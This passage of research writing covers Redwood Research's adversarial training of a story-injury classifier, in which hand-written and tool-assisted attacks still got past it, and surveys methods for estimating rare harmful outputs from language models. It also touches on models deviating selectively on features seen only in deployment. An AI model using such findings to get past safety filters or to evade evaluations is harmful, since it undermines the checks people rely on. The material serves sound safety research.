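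The researchers started with 166,210 labelled examples and ran three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand to fool the classifier, and GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. Contractors then wrote another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The new examples from each round replaced an equal number of the original ones.

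They also set a very strict threshold. The final classifier blocked every sentence it gave more than a 0.18% probability of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
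| Estimated failures per 100,000 released sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The difference in failure rates is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals are 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6 per 100,000. Most of the reliability on ordinary text came from the strict threshold. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attacks took, but they still succeeded in under an hour.

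Later in 2022, Redwood Research published a more critical assessment. One of the researchers had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a sentence in which a character dies violently, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline cases, so training on them did not remove the worst failures. Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. That would be a milder form of the third gap, in which a feature separates the training examples from the cases that matter.

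Ziegler and colleagues also tried including the adversarial examples three to five times as often. This seemed to have almost no effect, although they did not measure it rigorously. The classifier did not fit these examples well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled over 99% of the tool-assisted examples held out for validation as harmless.

Redwood Research's experiment is limited evidence about selective deviation, because a small model can miss an injury simply by misunderstanding the text. Redwood argued that the most worrying catastrophes require skill, so a capable model should find them easy to avoid if training gives it the right incentives, but the experiment did not test this.

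### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer who cannot find a failure might still estimate how likely one is. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the original distribution p, and weights each one by p(x)/q(x), the same ratio used to correct a training set for a different target. But if q never produces a failing input, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton point out that the method is therefore at least as hard as the adversary's search.

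Wu and Hilton also tried estimating the probability of failure without finding an example of one. Their method splits the model's internal activations into two components, treats these as independent, and recombines them, so that n samples yield n² artificial ones. They tested it on language models with one to four layers and outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Both this method and importance sampling were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the recombination method because training could lower its estimate directly, which might reduce failures that no search has found.

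Parulekar and Liu continued this work in models of the same size. Their method moves through a series of thresholds, each closer to the failure. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method often beat Wu and Hilton's activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the activation method could do better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to overestimate.

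In larger models, researchers have made more progress on estimating how often a known question gets a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe and reweighting the results. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a safe result on one wording is weak evidence about another.

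Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used results from tested queries to predict the risk across a much larger number. They scored each query as −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the query produces a bad output. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises. Extending a line fitted to the ten highest scores predicts the worst query's score in a larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so it does not account for a feature that appears only in deployment.

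Newer methods use samples more efficiently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) periodically shifts the sampling budget to partial answers that look more likely to end in a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Its estimates apply to prompts generated with the help of another language model, and real users may send different ones.

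All of these methods need a way to recognize a failure. A judge can identify instructions for making a poison by reading them, but can't tell from a reported risk of 0.1% whether the true risk is 0.1% or 5%.
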